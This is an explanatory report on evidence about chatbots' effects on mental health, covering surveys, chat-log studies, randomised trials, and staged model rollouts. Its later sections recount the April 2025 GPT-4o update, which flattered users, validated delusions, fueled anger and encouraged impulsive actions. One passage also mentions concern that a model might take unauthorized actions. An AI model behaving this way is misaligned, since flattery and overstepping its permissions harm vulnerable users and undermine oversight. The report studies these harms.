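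A stricter standard would require a randomised trial that changes the phone itself and checks whether people comply. Castelo and colleagues describe theirs as the first to do this, which makes the lag 13 years. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* describes an earlier German trial that relied on self-reported use, in which people gave up their phones for a week or used them for an hour less each day. Both groups became less depressed and anxious, and four months later the benefits were larger among those who had only cut down.

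The stricter standard gives a later date but not necessarily a more useful answer. The Spanish study covers severe illness among teenagers across whole provinces over 12 years. The phone trial lasted two weeks and covers adults, most of whom wanted to use their phones less. A parent deciding when to give a child a phone would want to know how growing up with one affects teenagers, and neither study isolates that effect. The wait for a study that does has already passed 14 years, and it may never end in countries where almost every teenager has a phone.

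## Chatbots: what is known four years after launch

Four years after ChatGPT's launch, no study supports an estimate of chatbots' effect on the mental health of a whole population. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a 2026 review, describes dependence on chatbots and the displacement of other relationships as documented in some groups of users but "not yet quantified as population-level causal effects". Researchers have surveys of who uses chatbots for support, accounts from people who say they were harmed, analyses of chat logs, and several randomised trials lasting two to twelve weeks. Trials of general-purpose chatbots have found little change in adults' average mood, though in one, regular users became less lonely when they stopped using AI.

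### How many young people ask chatbots for support

*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports that 19.2 percent of Americans aged 12 to 21 surveyed in November 2025 said they had used a chatbot for mental health advice. A similar survey in February and March 2025 had found 13.1 percent. With about 1,000 people in each survey, chance alone would rarely produce a six-point rise. The surveys were about nine months apart, though RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) describes the gap as a year. By November, nearly as many young people had used a chatbot for advice as had received counseling from a professional (19.8 percent).

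Estimates from England are much further apart. *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents* (Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues, 2026) found that 2.7 percent of 24,132 pupils had used AI for mental health support in the past year. The Youth Endowment Fund's *One in four teens turn to AI chatbots for mental health support* reports 25 percent among nearly 11,000 teenagers in England and Wales. The samples are too large for chance to explain the ninefold difference.

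The wording of the questions probably explains much of the difference. The American survey asked about using chatbots for advice or help "when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed". A girl who asked ChatGPT how to calm down before an exam could truthfully say yes. The survey of 24,132 pupils asked what mental health support they had used and listed AI among options that ranged from websites to specialist services. The same girl might not think of that as mental health support. Okechukwu and colleagues accept that asking this way may have produced a lower estimate.

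Age also affects the estimates. The average English pupil was 14, and in the American survey the odds of using a chatbot for advice were more than three times as high at ages 18 to 21 as at ages 12 to 14. But age explains little of the gap with the Youth Endowment Fund's estimate, which comes from a survey of 13- to 17-year-olds. Estimates vary even more across studies of all ages. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites a review in which the share of AI users who used it for mental health ranged from 3 to 70 percent. The rise from 13.1 to 19.2 percent is more reliable than any single estimate because it comes from two similar surveys by the same research group.

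The share of teenagers who use chatbots for support determines how much any effect on them is diluted in the average for all teenagers. If using a chatbot for support changes a teenager's mood by 0.1 SD, the average moves by 0.025 SD when 25 percent of teenagers do this, but by less than 0.003 SD when 2.7 percent do.

About 92 percent of the American users called the advice somewhat or very helpful, and 56 percent of the English users called it helpful. These ratings do not show that chatbots made users better off, and RAND notes that they may reflect chatbots' tendency to flatter people. Comparing users with non-users would not help either, because English pupils were more likely to use AI for support if they were often lonely, had ever harmed themselves or had more symptoms of depression and anxiety. Users would therefore look worse off than non-users even if the chatbots were helping them.

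### Reports of delusions and other harms

The 185 accounts in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* came from an online form run by the Human Line Project, a support group for people affected by chatbots. Of these, 95 came from users and 90 from relatives, partners or others who knew them. Clinicians judged that 102 accounts described delusions and that the chatbot had validated the beliefs in 50 of those. Four accounts described a death by suicide. Only about 6 percent mentioned an earlier diagnosis of a psychotic disorder.

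Nobody can calculate a rate from the accounts, because the share of affected people who filled in the form is unknown. At the international rate estimated by Jongsma and colleagues, about 240,000 of 900 million ChatGPT users would develop a psychotic disorder each year even if chatbots had no effect. All 102 people with apparent delusions could be among those who would have become ill anyway. Chatbots could also have caused thousands of cases in families who have never heard of the form.

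Most of the 86 accounts with a date placed the start of the harm between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI released an excessively flattering update to GPT-4o, and ChatGPT began to remember details across conversations. These changes may have contributed to the harm, but the timing is hard to interpret. The number of users was also growing, and the form started collecting accounts in August 2025, when events from the previous few months would have been fresh in people's minds.

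Reports are more useful for showing how harm might happen. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, describes an analysis of nearly 400,000 messages from 19 people. It suggested that a person may start a delusion and that the chatbot then helps to keep it going. The founder of the Human Line Project told Mills Rodrigo that only about 5 percent of the conversations that ended in delusion or psychosis began with someone seeking therapy. If so, a study that recruited only people who use chatbots for mental health would miss most of these cases. (Among the 185 accounts, 18 percent gave emotional support or mental health as a reason for use, but not all of those accounts involve delusions.)

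The accounts also show a problem with asking users whether a chatbot has harmed them. Relatives and others reported that the user had lost insight (the ability to recognize that something was wrong) 38 percentage points more often than users reported it about themselves. Someone who is delusional may well say in a survey that the chatbot has helped them a great deal.

### Looking for distress in chat logs

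In October 2025, OpenAI, which has the conversations themselves, estimated that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 percent had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, those shares would be about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

These figures show how many people in serious distress may be using a chatbot, which is a good reason to make its answers safe, but they don't show what caused the distress. Some of these users were ill before they opened ChatGPT, and others opened it because they were in crisis. The share could be the same whether ChatGPT had led thousands of people away from suicide or towards it. To learn about cause, OpenAI would need the same measure for similar people who don't use ChatGPT, but it has no chat logs for them.

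Small errors in the software that reads the conversations also matter when the signs are this rare. Suppose 0.07 percent of users show signs of psychosis or mania. If the software finds all of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 other users, it will flag 0.17 percent of users, and more than half of those flags will be false alarms.

Chat logs are also a poor guide to ordinary depression. Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, collected 187,093 conversations from 766 people who also filled in a depression questionnaire. The quarter of participants with at least moderate symptoms had a larger share of conversations about mental health (5.7 percent, against 3.1 percent for the others) and more conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. But the researchers' best model for identifying these participants from their language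 found only about half of them, and about two thirds of the people it flagged had mild symptoms or none.

That model relied on the kinds of words people used, so a more capable one might do better. For now, a company has to ask its users to find out whether they are depressed. The study cannot show whether ChatGPT affected anyone's symptoms, because participants filled in the questionnaire only once.

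Logs are better at showing how unevenly people use a chatbot. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers on more than 3 million conversations and surveyed 4,076 users, focusing on people who talk to ChatGPT by voice. Most conversations were neutral or practical, and a small number of users had a disproportionate share of the emotional ones. If chatbots mainly harm or help this small group, average outcomes across all users will barely change.

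### Following companion users over time

Surveying the same people twice can show whether use comes before a decline in well-being. In *Living with AI Companions*, people who used Character.AI more intensively at the start tended to use it more intensively a year later. Those who were heavy users a year later had lower well-being and spent less time with other people. After accounting for later use, the paper found no significant link between heavier use at the start and later well-being.

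This fits the idea that chatbots displace human company, but the estimated link from early use through later use to well-being is small, at about 0.03 SD. The direction is also uncertain, because later use, time with other people and later well-being all come from the same survey. Someone who lost touch with friends during the year might have turned to Character.AI as a result.

Public posts go back further and do not depend on memory. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) identified 3,451 Reddit users who wrote about using Replika, a companion chatbot, and compared each person's posts in the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum. They then compared these changes with those in similar Reddit users who discussed other chatbots, voice assistants such as Alexa, or no AI. After people joined a Replika forum, their posts contained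 more language about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. The users also expressed more grief and wrote more about other people, so Yuan and colleagues describe the effects as mixed.

The study uses difference-in-differences, which is less convincing here than in the Facebook study by Braghieri and colleagues because people choose when to try Replika. One person in the study had been losing friends and wondered in a post whether Replika might help. That person's posts would probably have become lonelier anyway. Matching people on their earlier posts cannot account for a bereavement or breakup that happened just before they joined. People may also write more about loneliness simply because they have joined a forum where others do.

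### Trials that compare one chatbot with another

Random assignment removes the bias that arises when people choose for themselves whether to use a chatbot, but the result still depends on what the comparison group does instead. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They divided participants into nine groups by combining three ways of talking (text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice) with three kinds of topic (personal, non-personal or anything they liked). All nine groups used the chatbot, so the trial did not compare users with non-users.

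By the end of the study, participants were slightly less lonely and socialized slightly less. The study had no group that went without a chatbot, so the researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT caused either change. They note that holidays or the season might explain both.

The first version of the paper, in March 2025, reported that people who used voice were less lonely and less dependent on ChatGPT than people who used text. According to *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), an updated version found no significant effects of the assigned conditions. The first analysis adjusted for how long people used ChatGPT each day, which itself depended on their group. People averaged 4.4 minutes with text and 6.2 with the expressive voice. The adjustment undid part of the randomisation because, at six minutes a day, for example, it compared unusually keen text users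 with typical users of the expressive voice.

The trial's best-known result is that heavier users in every group ended the month lonelier and more dependent. But participants chose how long to talk, so, as with a survey, the result can't establish that heavier use caused either outcome, even though the researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start.

In a larger British trial, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*) altered the internal workings of Llama 3.1, a model anyone can download, to make five versions ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned 2,028 adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Emotional health differed by 0.00 SD between people with warm and cold versions (95 percent confidence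 interval −0.05 to +0.05).

This null result is informative because the whole interval lies within the 0.06 SD threshold used earlier for an effect large enough to matter. At this level of use, making a chatbot warmer does not noticeably change average emotional health within a month.

An AI's warmth does change how attached people become to it. Participants with warm versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on a 100-point scale, and were more interested in having an AI companion in the future. Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who increasingly wanted to talk to the AI while liking it less, a pattern they compare to early dependence. They estimate that one additional person shows this pattern for every 23 who get a warm version instead of a cold one. The trial lasted four weeks, so it cannot show whether those people would be worse off after a year.

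The same trial also shows why comparing two uses of a chatbot can mislead. Participants assigned to discuss emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to discuss politics (−0.06 SD, with an interval from −0.11 to −0.01). This difference may reflect a benefit from political conversations rather than harm from emotional ones. Compared with 1,506 people who had talked to the AI only once, the emotional group was about the same and the political group was better off. This is only tentative evidence, because the people who talked only once were in a separate study, without random assignment between the two.

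### Apps built to improve well-being

The clearest benefits come from chatbots designed to support mental health. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested Flourish, an app whose chatbot suggests exercises such as writing in a journal or complimenting someone. The researchers randomly assigned 486 students at three US campuses to use the app at least twice a week for six weeks or to join a waiting list. By the sixth week, students with the app scored 0.33 SD higher on positive mood than those on the waiting list. Their loneliness also fell slightly more, and their sense of belonging rose. Negative mood, depression, anxiety and stress did not change significantly.

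Students on a waiting list know they are not getting the app, so some of the improvement may come from expecting the app to help. The researchers also tested many outcomes, and most of the significant results had p-values between 0.02 and 0.05, so one or two may be due to chance. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third owns shares in it.

Another trial dealt with expectations better by including an established treatment. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health*, assigned 977 university students to an AI program, group therapy or a waiting list for 12 weeks. The AI program reduced anxiety more than either alternative, and the advantage remained three months later. It also reduced depression compared with the waiting list. Students in group therapy presumably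 expected to feel better too, so expectations are less likely to explain the AI program's advantage over group therapy.

These trials are good evidence that a chatbot can improve some students' well-being. They do not show that ChatGPT does, since most people use it for other things and it does not follow a treatment plan. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) is a pilot with the right design to test this, since it assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or no chatbot. But with about 60 people per group, it can reliably detect only effects of about 0.5 standard deviations or more.

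### Two weeks without AI

The most direct evidence on general-purpose chatbots comes from an experiment in which people stopped using them. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to go without AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. They adapted the design from Allcott and colleagues' study of Facebook and Instagram. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses and checked whether participants had sent ChatGPT messages from another device. Eighty-four percent of participants used ChatGPT most often for productivity.

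Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. The published p-value of 0.028 implies a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.19. The 14-day group also reported seeing more people in person and having more social support, but the groups did not differ significantly in time spent working. Mood and general well-being did not change significantly.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that people now bring to AI the small requests they used to make of each other. Some participants described asking relatives for recipes or working through ideas with colleagues during the two weeks. This is plausible, but only about 8 percent of the written answers explicitly mentioned turning to people instead of AI, and 42 percent reported little or no change in their social lives. If the explanation is right, the trial may understate the effect on a community, because it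 measures only the person who asks for help, and the colleague who is asked also gains some company.

The result is uncertain for several reasons. In the one-day group, 26 percent of participants dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14 percent of the 14-day group, who stood to earn much more for taking part. If less lonely people were more likely to leave the one-day group, the 14-day group would look better by comparison. The researchers also departed from their planned analysis. An alternative analysis closer to the plan, which corrected for dropout, gave estimates of a similar size, making both problems less serious. But participants knew which group they were in, and the result only just reached significance. An estimate below about 0.09 SD would not have been significant, so chance may have exaggerated the effect.

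A follow-up survey two weeks after the break provides some support. Among the 442 people who answered it, the 14-day group was still less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.16 SD, and said they used AI less. A new trial would need about 1,600 people per group to confirm an effect of 0.10 SD with a single survey at the end, or fewer with repeated surveys.

The trial also provides evidence on whether heavier use is worse. Fang and colleagues found that people who talked to ChatGPT for longer ended up lonelier. If long conversations were the cause, the heaviest users should have gained most from stopping, but Zhao and colleagues found no sign that the effect of stopping depended on how much people used ChatGPT each day. The effect was larger among people who had started using ChatGPT earlier. That could mean the effects of use build up over years, or that early adopters differ from later ones.

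### How large an effect is still possible

| Trial | Groups compared | Participants | Length | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Nine ways of using ChatGPT | 981 | 4 weeks | No significant differences between groups in the updated version |
| Kirk and colleagues | Warm and cold chatbots | 2,028 | 4 weeks | Emotional health differed by 0.00 SD (−0.05 to +0.05) |
| Cachia and colleagues | Flourish app and waiting list | 486 | 6 weeks | Positive mood 0.33 SD better with the app; depression unchanged |
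| Shoshani and colleagues | AI program, group therapy and waiting list | 977 | 12 weeks | Anxiety fell most with the AI program |
| Zhao and colleagues | 14 days and one day without AI | 625 | 2 weeks | Loneliness 0.10 SD lower without AI (0.01 to 0.19); mood unchanged |

The trial by Zhao and colleagues gives the best available bound on the effect of general-purpose chatbots on mood. In the follow-up survey, the 14-day group's mood was 0.08 SD better, and the p-value implies a confidence interval from about −0.07 to +0.22. The effect during the two weeks was not significant either. If the researchers measured mood about as precisely as loneliness, the two-week result rules out effects much larger than 0.2 SD in either direction.

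This is a wide range. Suppose 25 percent of users would be depressed without chatbots. If chatbots worsened everyone's mood by 0.2 SD, the share would rise to about 32 percent, and if they improved it by 0.2 SD, the share would fall to about 19 percent. Among 300 million users, that would mean anywhere from 20 million more people with depression to 18 million fewer. The range easily includes both the effect that Allcott and colleagues found for leaving Facebook and no effect.

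The bound also applies only to short breaks among people like the participants, who used ChatGPT every day and would give it up for $40 a week. Kirk and colleagues found a much narrower bound, which implies that a warmer chatbot is unlikely to change users' average emotional health within a month, but it does not show whether people would be better off with no chatbot.

These trials studied only adults and university students, so they cannot rule out even large harms to younger teenagers. They also tell us almost nothing about how large the risk of psychosis could be. Even if none of the 2,028 people in the British trial developed psychosis during the month, the true rate could still be more than 60 times the normal rate.

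Evidence on short-term effects has arrived much sooner than it did for social media. About 40 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI by late 2024, and the trial by Zhao and colleagues appeared two years later, in November 2026. For Facebook, a trial of similar quality took about 15 years. Zhao and colleagues published their results four months after their last survey, while Allcott and colleagues took more than four years. This counts against the premise that research has not sped up, at least for effects that appear within weeks.

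No one has yet produced a chatbot equivalent of the college study by Braghieri and colleagues. Researchers cannot repeat that study's design in the United States because ChatGPT opened to everyone there on the same day. Zhao and colleagues point out that the number of people who have never used AI is also shrinking, which makes it harder to study what happens when someone starts using it.

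## Staged rollouts: what releasing in steps can and cannot reveal

Companies use the phrase "staged rollout" for four practices. They may hold back the stronger versions of a model, give the model only to chosen partners, raise the share of users who have it from 1 to 100 percent over a few days, or release it to one group after another in random order. Each can catch some problems early, but only a release in random order, with enough time between groups, can provide a credible estimate of how a model affects a population's mental health.

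### Stronger versions and chosen partners

In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest. OpenAI feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news or impersonate others in emails, according to its account of the release, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). It found little misuse and eventually published all four. The stages gave OpenAI time to look for misuse, but anyone could download each version as soon as it came out, so there was no similar group of people without access to compare with users. OpenAI therefore could not have used the stages to detect a small change in the public's mood.

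Holding back a model also works only while the company controls it. Stability AI planned to let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a hosted service before publishing the model itself. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), someone leaked the model 12 days after the service opened.

The best-known recent case of restricting a model to partners is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026. The model was so good at finding security flaws that Anthropic wanted defenders to have it first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists launch partners such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, plus more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Two months later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes both as the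 same underlying model. Fable 5 has safeguards that hand some risky requests to a weaker model, while selected defenders get Mythos 5 with some of those safeguards lifted. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the versions it released in November.

OpenAI began a phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, initially limiting it to businesses (Ruberry, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, 2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two reasons for caution: people might use the model for cyberattacks, and the model might take unauthorized actions itself.

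Partners like these can reveal a lot about security but almost nothing about loneliness or depression. They are mostly engineers using the model at work, so researchers could not usefully compare them with the public. A small, hand-picked group is more useful for finding malfunctions, because a single case can be enough to reveal one. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some of its staff a model trained for long tasks. The staff ran into kinds of failure that OpenAI's tests had missed, and the company paused access.

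### From 1 percent to 100 percent in a few days

Software companies often give an update to a small share of users, check that nothing breaks, and then raise the share. If the company picks the first users at random, the rollout is a randomised trial, and it can be very large. One percent of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, for example, is 12 million people.

The weakness is that the first stage is so short. Detecting a 20 percent rise in new cases of psychosis takes about 1.7 million people per group for a year. Following 12 million people for three days gives only about 100,000 person-years, a seventeenth of what is needed, and most people who became ill in those three days would not be diagnosed until much later. Twelve million people are far more than enough to detect an effect on mood, but three days may be too short for one to develop. Once everyone has the update, the first users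 have had it only three days longer than the rest. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* gives several weeks, months or sometimes years as the time needed for substantial research on social effects.

### Twenty regions in random order

Medical researchers can combine a gradual release with a long comparison in a stepped-wedge trial. Whole groups of people, such as the patients of a hospital or the residents of a town, start receiving a treatment at different times, in a random order, until every group receives it.

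Suppose a company wants its chatbot to remember past conversations. It divides a country into twenty regions and randomly assigns them to four waves of five. The first wave gets the feature on January 1, and the others follow on April 1, July 1 and October 1. Researchers survey 500 people in each region every month, starting the December before the first release. Suppose also that the share of people in distress would have risen by one percentage point every three months without the feature, and that the feature adds two points within three months of its release in a region.

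The table gives the results of every third survey. Bold figures come from regions that already have the feature.

| Regions that get the feature in | December | March | June | September | December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 25% | **28%** | **29%** | **30%** | **31%** |
| April | 25% | 26% | **29%** | **30%** | **31%** |
| July | 25% | 26% | 27% | **30%** | **31%** |
| October | 25% | 26% | 27% | 28% | **31%** |

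In March, distress is at 28 percent in regions with the feature and 26 percent in the others. This two-point difference is the feature's true effect, and the June and September surveys show the same difference. Hargreaves, Copas and colleagues (2015), in *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial*, call this a vertical comparison because it stays within one column of the table. A horizontal comparison follows one row. In the January regions, distress rises by three points between December and March, which overstates the effect because distress would have risen by one point without the feature.

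Pooling all the surveys is even worse. The bold figures average 30 percent and the others 26 percent, so the feature appears to add four points, twice its real effect. This happens because the surveys of people with the feature took place later on average, after distress had risen for other reasons. Researchers can correct for this by comparing regions at the same date. However, a review cited in a talk in the *Proceedings of the First International Conference on Stepped Wedge Trial Design* (2016) found that 67 percent of published stepped-wedge trials did not adjust for such trends.

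By the final December, every region has the feature. Researchers can still compare people who have had it for different lengths of time, because the January regions got it nine months before the October ones. A harm that suddenly appeared after a year of use would show up in the January regions first. But if the feature added its two points evenly over ten years, a nine-month head start would produce a difference of only 0.15 points. The time between the first and last waves therefore largely determines which harms a rollout can reveal.

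### Why the order has to be random

A company that chooses its own rollout order would probably start where it has the most customers or the fewest legal problems. If those places are big cities and rents rise there that spring, any distress the higher rents cause will look like an effect of the feature. Facebook's college-by-college launch had this weakness, and Braghieri and colleagues needed a lot of extra analysis to show that it probably did not explain their result.

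Hargreaves, Prost and colleagues (2015), in *How important is randomisation in a stepped wedge trial?*, discuss a hospital study that introduced an antibiotic management program in four wards, one after another, in an order the researchers chose. They argue that it is really a before-and-after study. The study may give the right answer, but it is hard to know whether it has.

If a company is going to release in steps anyway, for example because it lacks the computing power to serve everyone at once, choosing the order at random adds little delay. Hargreaves, Copas and colleagues consider a rollout that will be staged anyway the most convincing reason to run a stepped-wedge trial. They are more skeptical when researchers are sure that a treatment works and delay it in some places only to measure how well, because the people who wait lose a known benefit.

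People in regions still waiting for the new feature already have a chatbot, so even a perfect trial of this kind estimates only the effect of adding the feature. A company can use that estimate to decide whether to keep the feature, but a health ministry cannot use it to determine whether the country would be better off without chatbots.

### The price of randomising regions

Randomising regions captures spillover between friends who live in the same region, but it requires more participants because people in a region resemble each other.

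Detecting an effect of 0.085 SD takes about 2,200 people per group if chance assigns each person separately. With 500 people surveyed in each region and a within-region correlation of 0.01, the multiplier is:

1 + (500 − 1) × 0.01 = 5.99

Each group then needs about 13,000 people spread over 27 regions, but the example has only 20 regions in total. Surveying more people in each region would help only a little. At a correlation of 0.01, even a million people in one region provide no more information about the region's effect than 100 people chosen independently, so each group would still need at least 22 regions.

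Earlier surveys of the same regions help much more. Researchers can subtract each region's score before the release from its score afterwards and compare the changes, which removes lasting differences, such as people in some regions always being gloomier. If the differences between regions were perfectly stable, about nine regions per group would be enough, so twenty regions could be just enough while ten have the feature and ten do not. In reality, the differences shift as a factory closes in one region or a university opens in another, so the number needed is between nine and 27 per group. Because a stepped-wedge trial surveys each group repeatedly, it can need fewer groups than an ordinary trial that surveys each group once.

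A company can avoid most of this cost by randomising individuals, if it accepts that it will miss the effects on their friends.

### A randomised rollout in Nairobi

In early 2025, Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, carried out a randomised rollout of AI Consult, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The tool reads a clinician's notes during a visit and displays a green, yellow or red signal. Red means a possible safety problem, which the clinician has to acknowledge before going on. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on 39,849 visits at 15 clinics between January 30 and April 18.

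Penda randomly gave the tool to half the clinicians in each clinic. After some left the company, 57 clinicians had it and 49 did not. Randomising within clinics mattered because different clinics serve different kinds of patients. The tool also ran silently for the other clinicians, so Penda could see which warnings they would have received.

Doctors who did not know which clinicians had the tool then reviewed the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors, or one fewer treatment error in about every 14 visits.

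If Penda had judged AI Consult after four weeks, it might have concluded that the tool made little difference. In the first month, clinicians with the tool left only slightly fewer red warnings unresolved than colleagues for whom it ran silently. The effect grew after Penda began coaching the clinicians with the tool and showing them how they compared with their peers. Korom and colleagues also credit the coaching, so the result may not carry over to a clinic that simply installs the software.

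It is much less certain whether patients recovered better. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of patients seen by clinicians with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Detecting a difference of that size would take about 24,000 patients per group, and the calls produced data on fewer than 8,000. The trial was therefore large enough to measure errors, which are common, but too small to detect a difference of this size in recovery. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis, which is a reason to want a replication, although the random assignment and blinded reviewers limit how much this could have affected the result.

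### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released its April 2025 update to GPT-4o in stages, and the stages made the company more confident in a harmful product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update's results on standard tests generally looked good. The company then ran an A/B test, comparing a small number of users who had the update with users who had the old version. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people preferred, and how they used ChatGPT. The results were positive.

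Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. A test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, could have confirmed or dismissed their impression, but the company had none. OpenAI decided to trust the users' response. The rollout began on April 24 and reached everyone on April 25.

Users quickly complained that an update had made ChatGPT praise everything they wrote. OpenAI found that the update also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's instructions late on Sunday, April 27, and started restoring an older version on April 28.

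The episode looks worse in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. In the A/B test, users who had the update, known inside the company as HH, were more likely to return to ChatGPT every day. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss that problem.

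OpenAI restored a version from late March, known as GG, which was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, acknowledged at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to go back further because GG was better at math, science and coding than earlier versions. GG became the default again for hundreds of millions of people. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had a mental health crisis while talking with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Like other collections of reports, these cases cannot show how many crises GG or any other version caused.

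A larger A/B test would not have helped, because flattery raises the measures OpenAI was using. A user whose chatbot has just told him he is a genius will probably give it a thumbs up and come back the next day. The test correctly showed that users liked HH, and including ten times as many users would only have made that result more certain.

A test for sycophancy would very likely have caught the problem, and OpenAI has since added one. A survey of users' mood would have been less certain to catch it. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a warmer chatbot made people more attached to it within four weeks but left their average emotional health unchanged. Warmth differs from flattery, but a month-long survey of HH's users might also have found no change in average mood, even if a few users were becoming delusional. To find those few, OpenAI would have had to look for signs of distress in conversations,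 and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was not yet doing so.

The contrast between HH and GG also suggests that a fast rollout will miss problems that are mild or gradual. Users noticed HH within hours, perhaps because its tone changed overnight and anyone could see it in a single reply. GG's flattery seems to have been mild or gradual enough that it drew no comparable protest.

OpenAI promised to let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers could try updates early. Volunteers are likely to notice an irritating change in tone, but they are a poor sample for estimating effects on mood.

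### OpenAI's case for iterative deployment

OpenAI defends early release with a broader argument, which it calls iterative deployment. It treats each new model as a step towards the next, whereas a staged rollout divides the release of one model into steps.

OpenAI writes in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it used to expect artificial general intelligence to arrive in a sudden leap. In that case, it would make sense to practice by treating today's systems with far more caution than they seem to need, as OpenAI believes it did with GPT-2. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems. It thinks the best way to make the next one safe is to learn from how people use the current one, because laboratory tests and theory cannot predict everything that will go wrong. Gradual release also gives society time to adapt and lets people enjoy the benefits sooner. OpenAI accepts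 that some future models may be too risky for this approach and that it might limit them to trusted users.

The GPT-4o episode partly fits this argument. Within three days, real use revealed a flaw that OpenAI's tests had missed, which led the company to improve them. But OpenAI found the flaw by releasing the model on a service with 500 million weekly users.

In *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and each changes little, but that some new models may differ greatly from earlier ones. The April update suggests that even small changes are not always safe. OpenAI had expected it to be "fairly subtle" and concluded afterwards that there is no such thing as a small launch.

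Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, disputes the company's account of GPT-2. He points out that OpenAI released it in increments and shared what it learned at each step, which is what the company now recommends. He also fears that the argument shifts the burden of proof, so that OpenAI would keep releasing models unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. For population-level harms, this rule would almost never stop a release, because the evidence takes years and the danger is rarely imminent. The opposite rule would also do harm. If Penda had waited for proof that AI Consult improves patients' health, its clinicians would have kept making errors that the tool helps them avoid.

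The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, objects that nobody can learn from a mistake that kills everyone. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* argues for waiting when such a mistake is a real possibility. The objection is weaker for mental health, because a company can withdraw a harmful model and the rate of depression can fall again, though this cannot help people who have already died.

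Slow harms are a bigger problem for iterative deployment. OpenAI could correct sycophancy because users noticed it immediately. If a model instead makes people lonelier over two years, several later models will have been released with the same problem before anyone measures it.

### Competition, unequal access and rivals

A company that takes nine months to release a feature risks losing customers to one that takes two days. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange", told staff that competitive pressure had never been greater, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year.

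Companies can delay releases despite competition. Anthropic kept its Mythos-class models from the general public for two months, and OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks. Both companies acted because of the risk of cyberattacks, and neither cited mental health. Business customers could also pay for these models in the meantime. A delay to measure loneliness would be harder to justify to investors.

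A company would give up less by staggering only the feature in question. It could give everyone a new model's better coding at once and introduce its memory or friendlier tone in random order. A law that applied to all companies would also remove much of the competitive disadvantage, except against models that people can download and run themselves.

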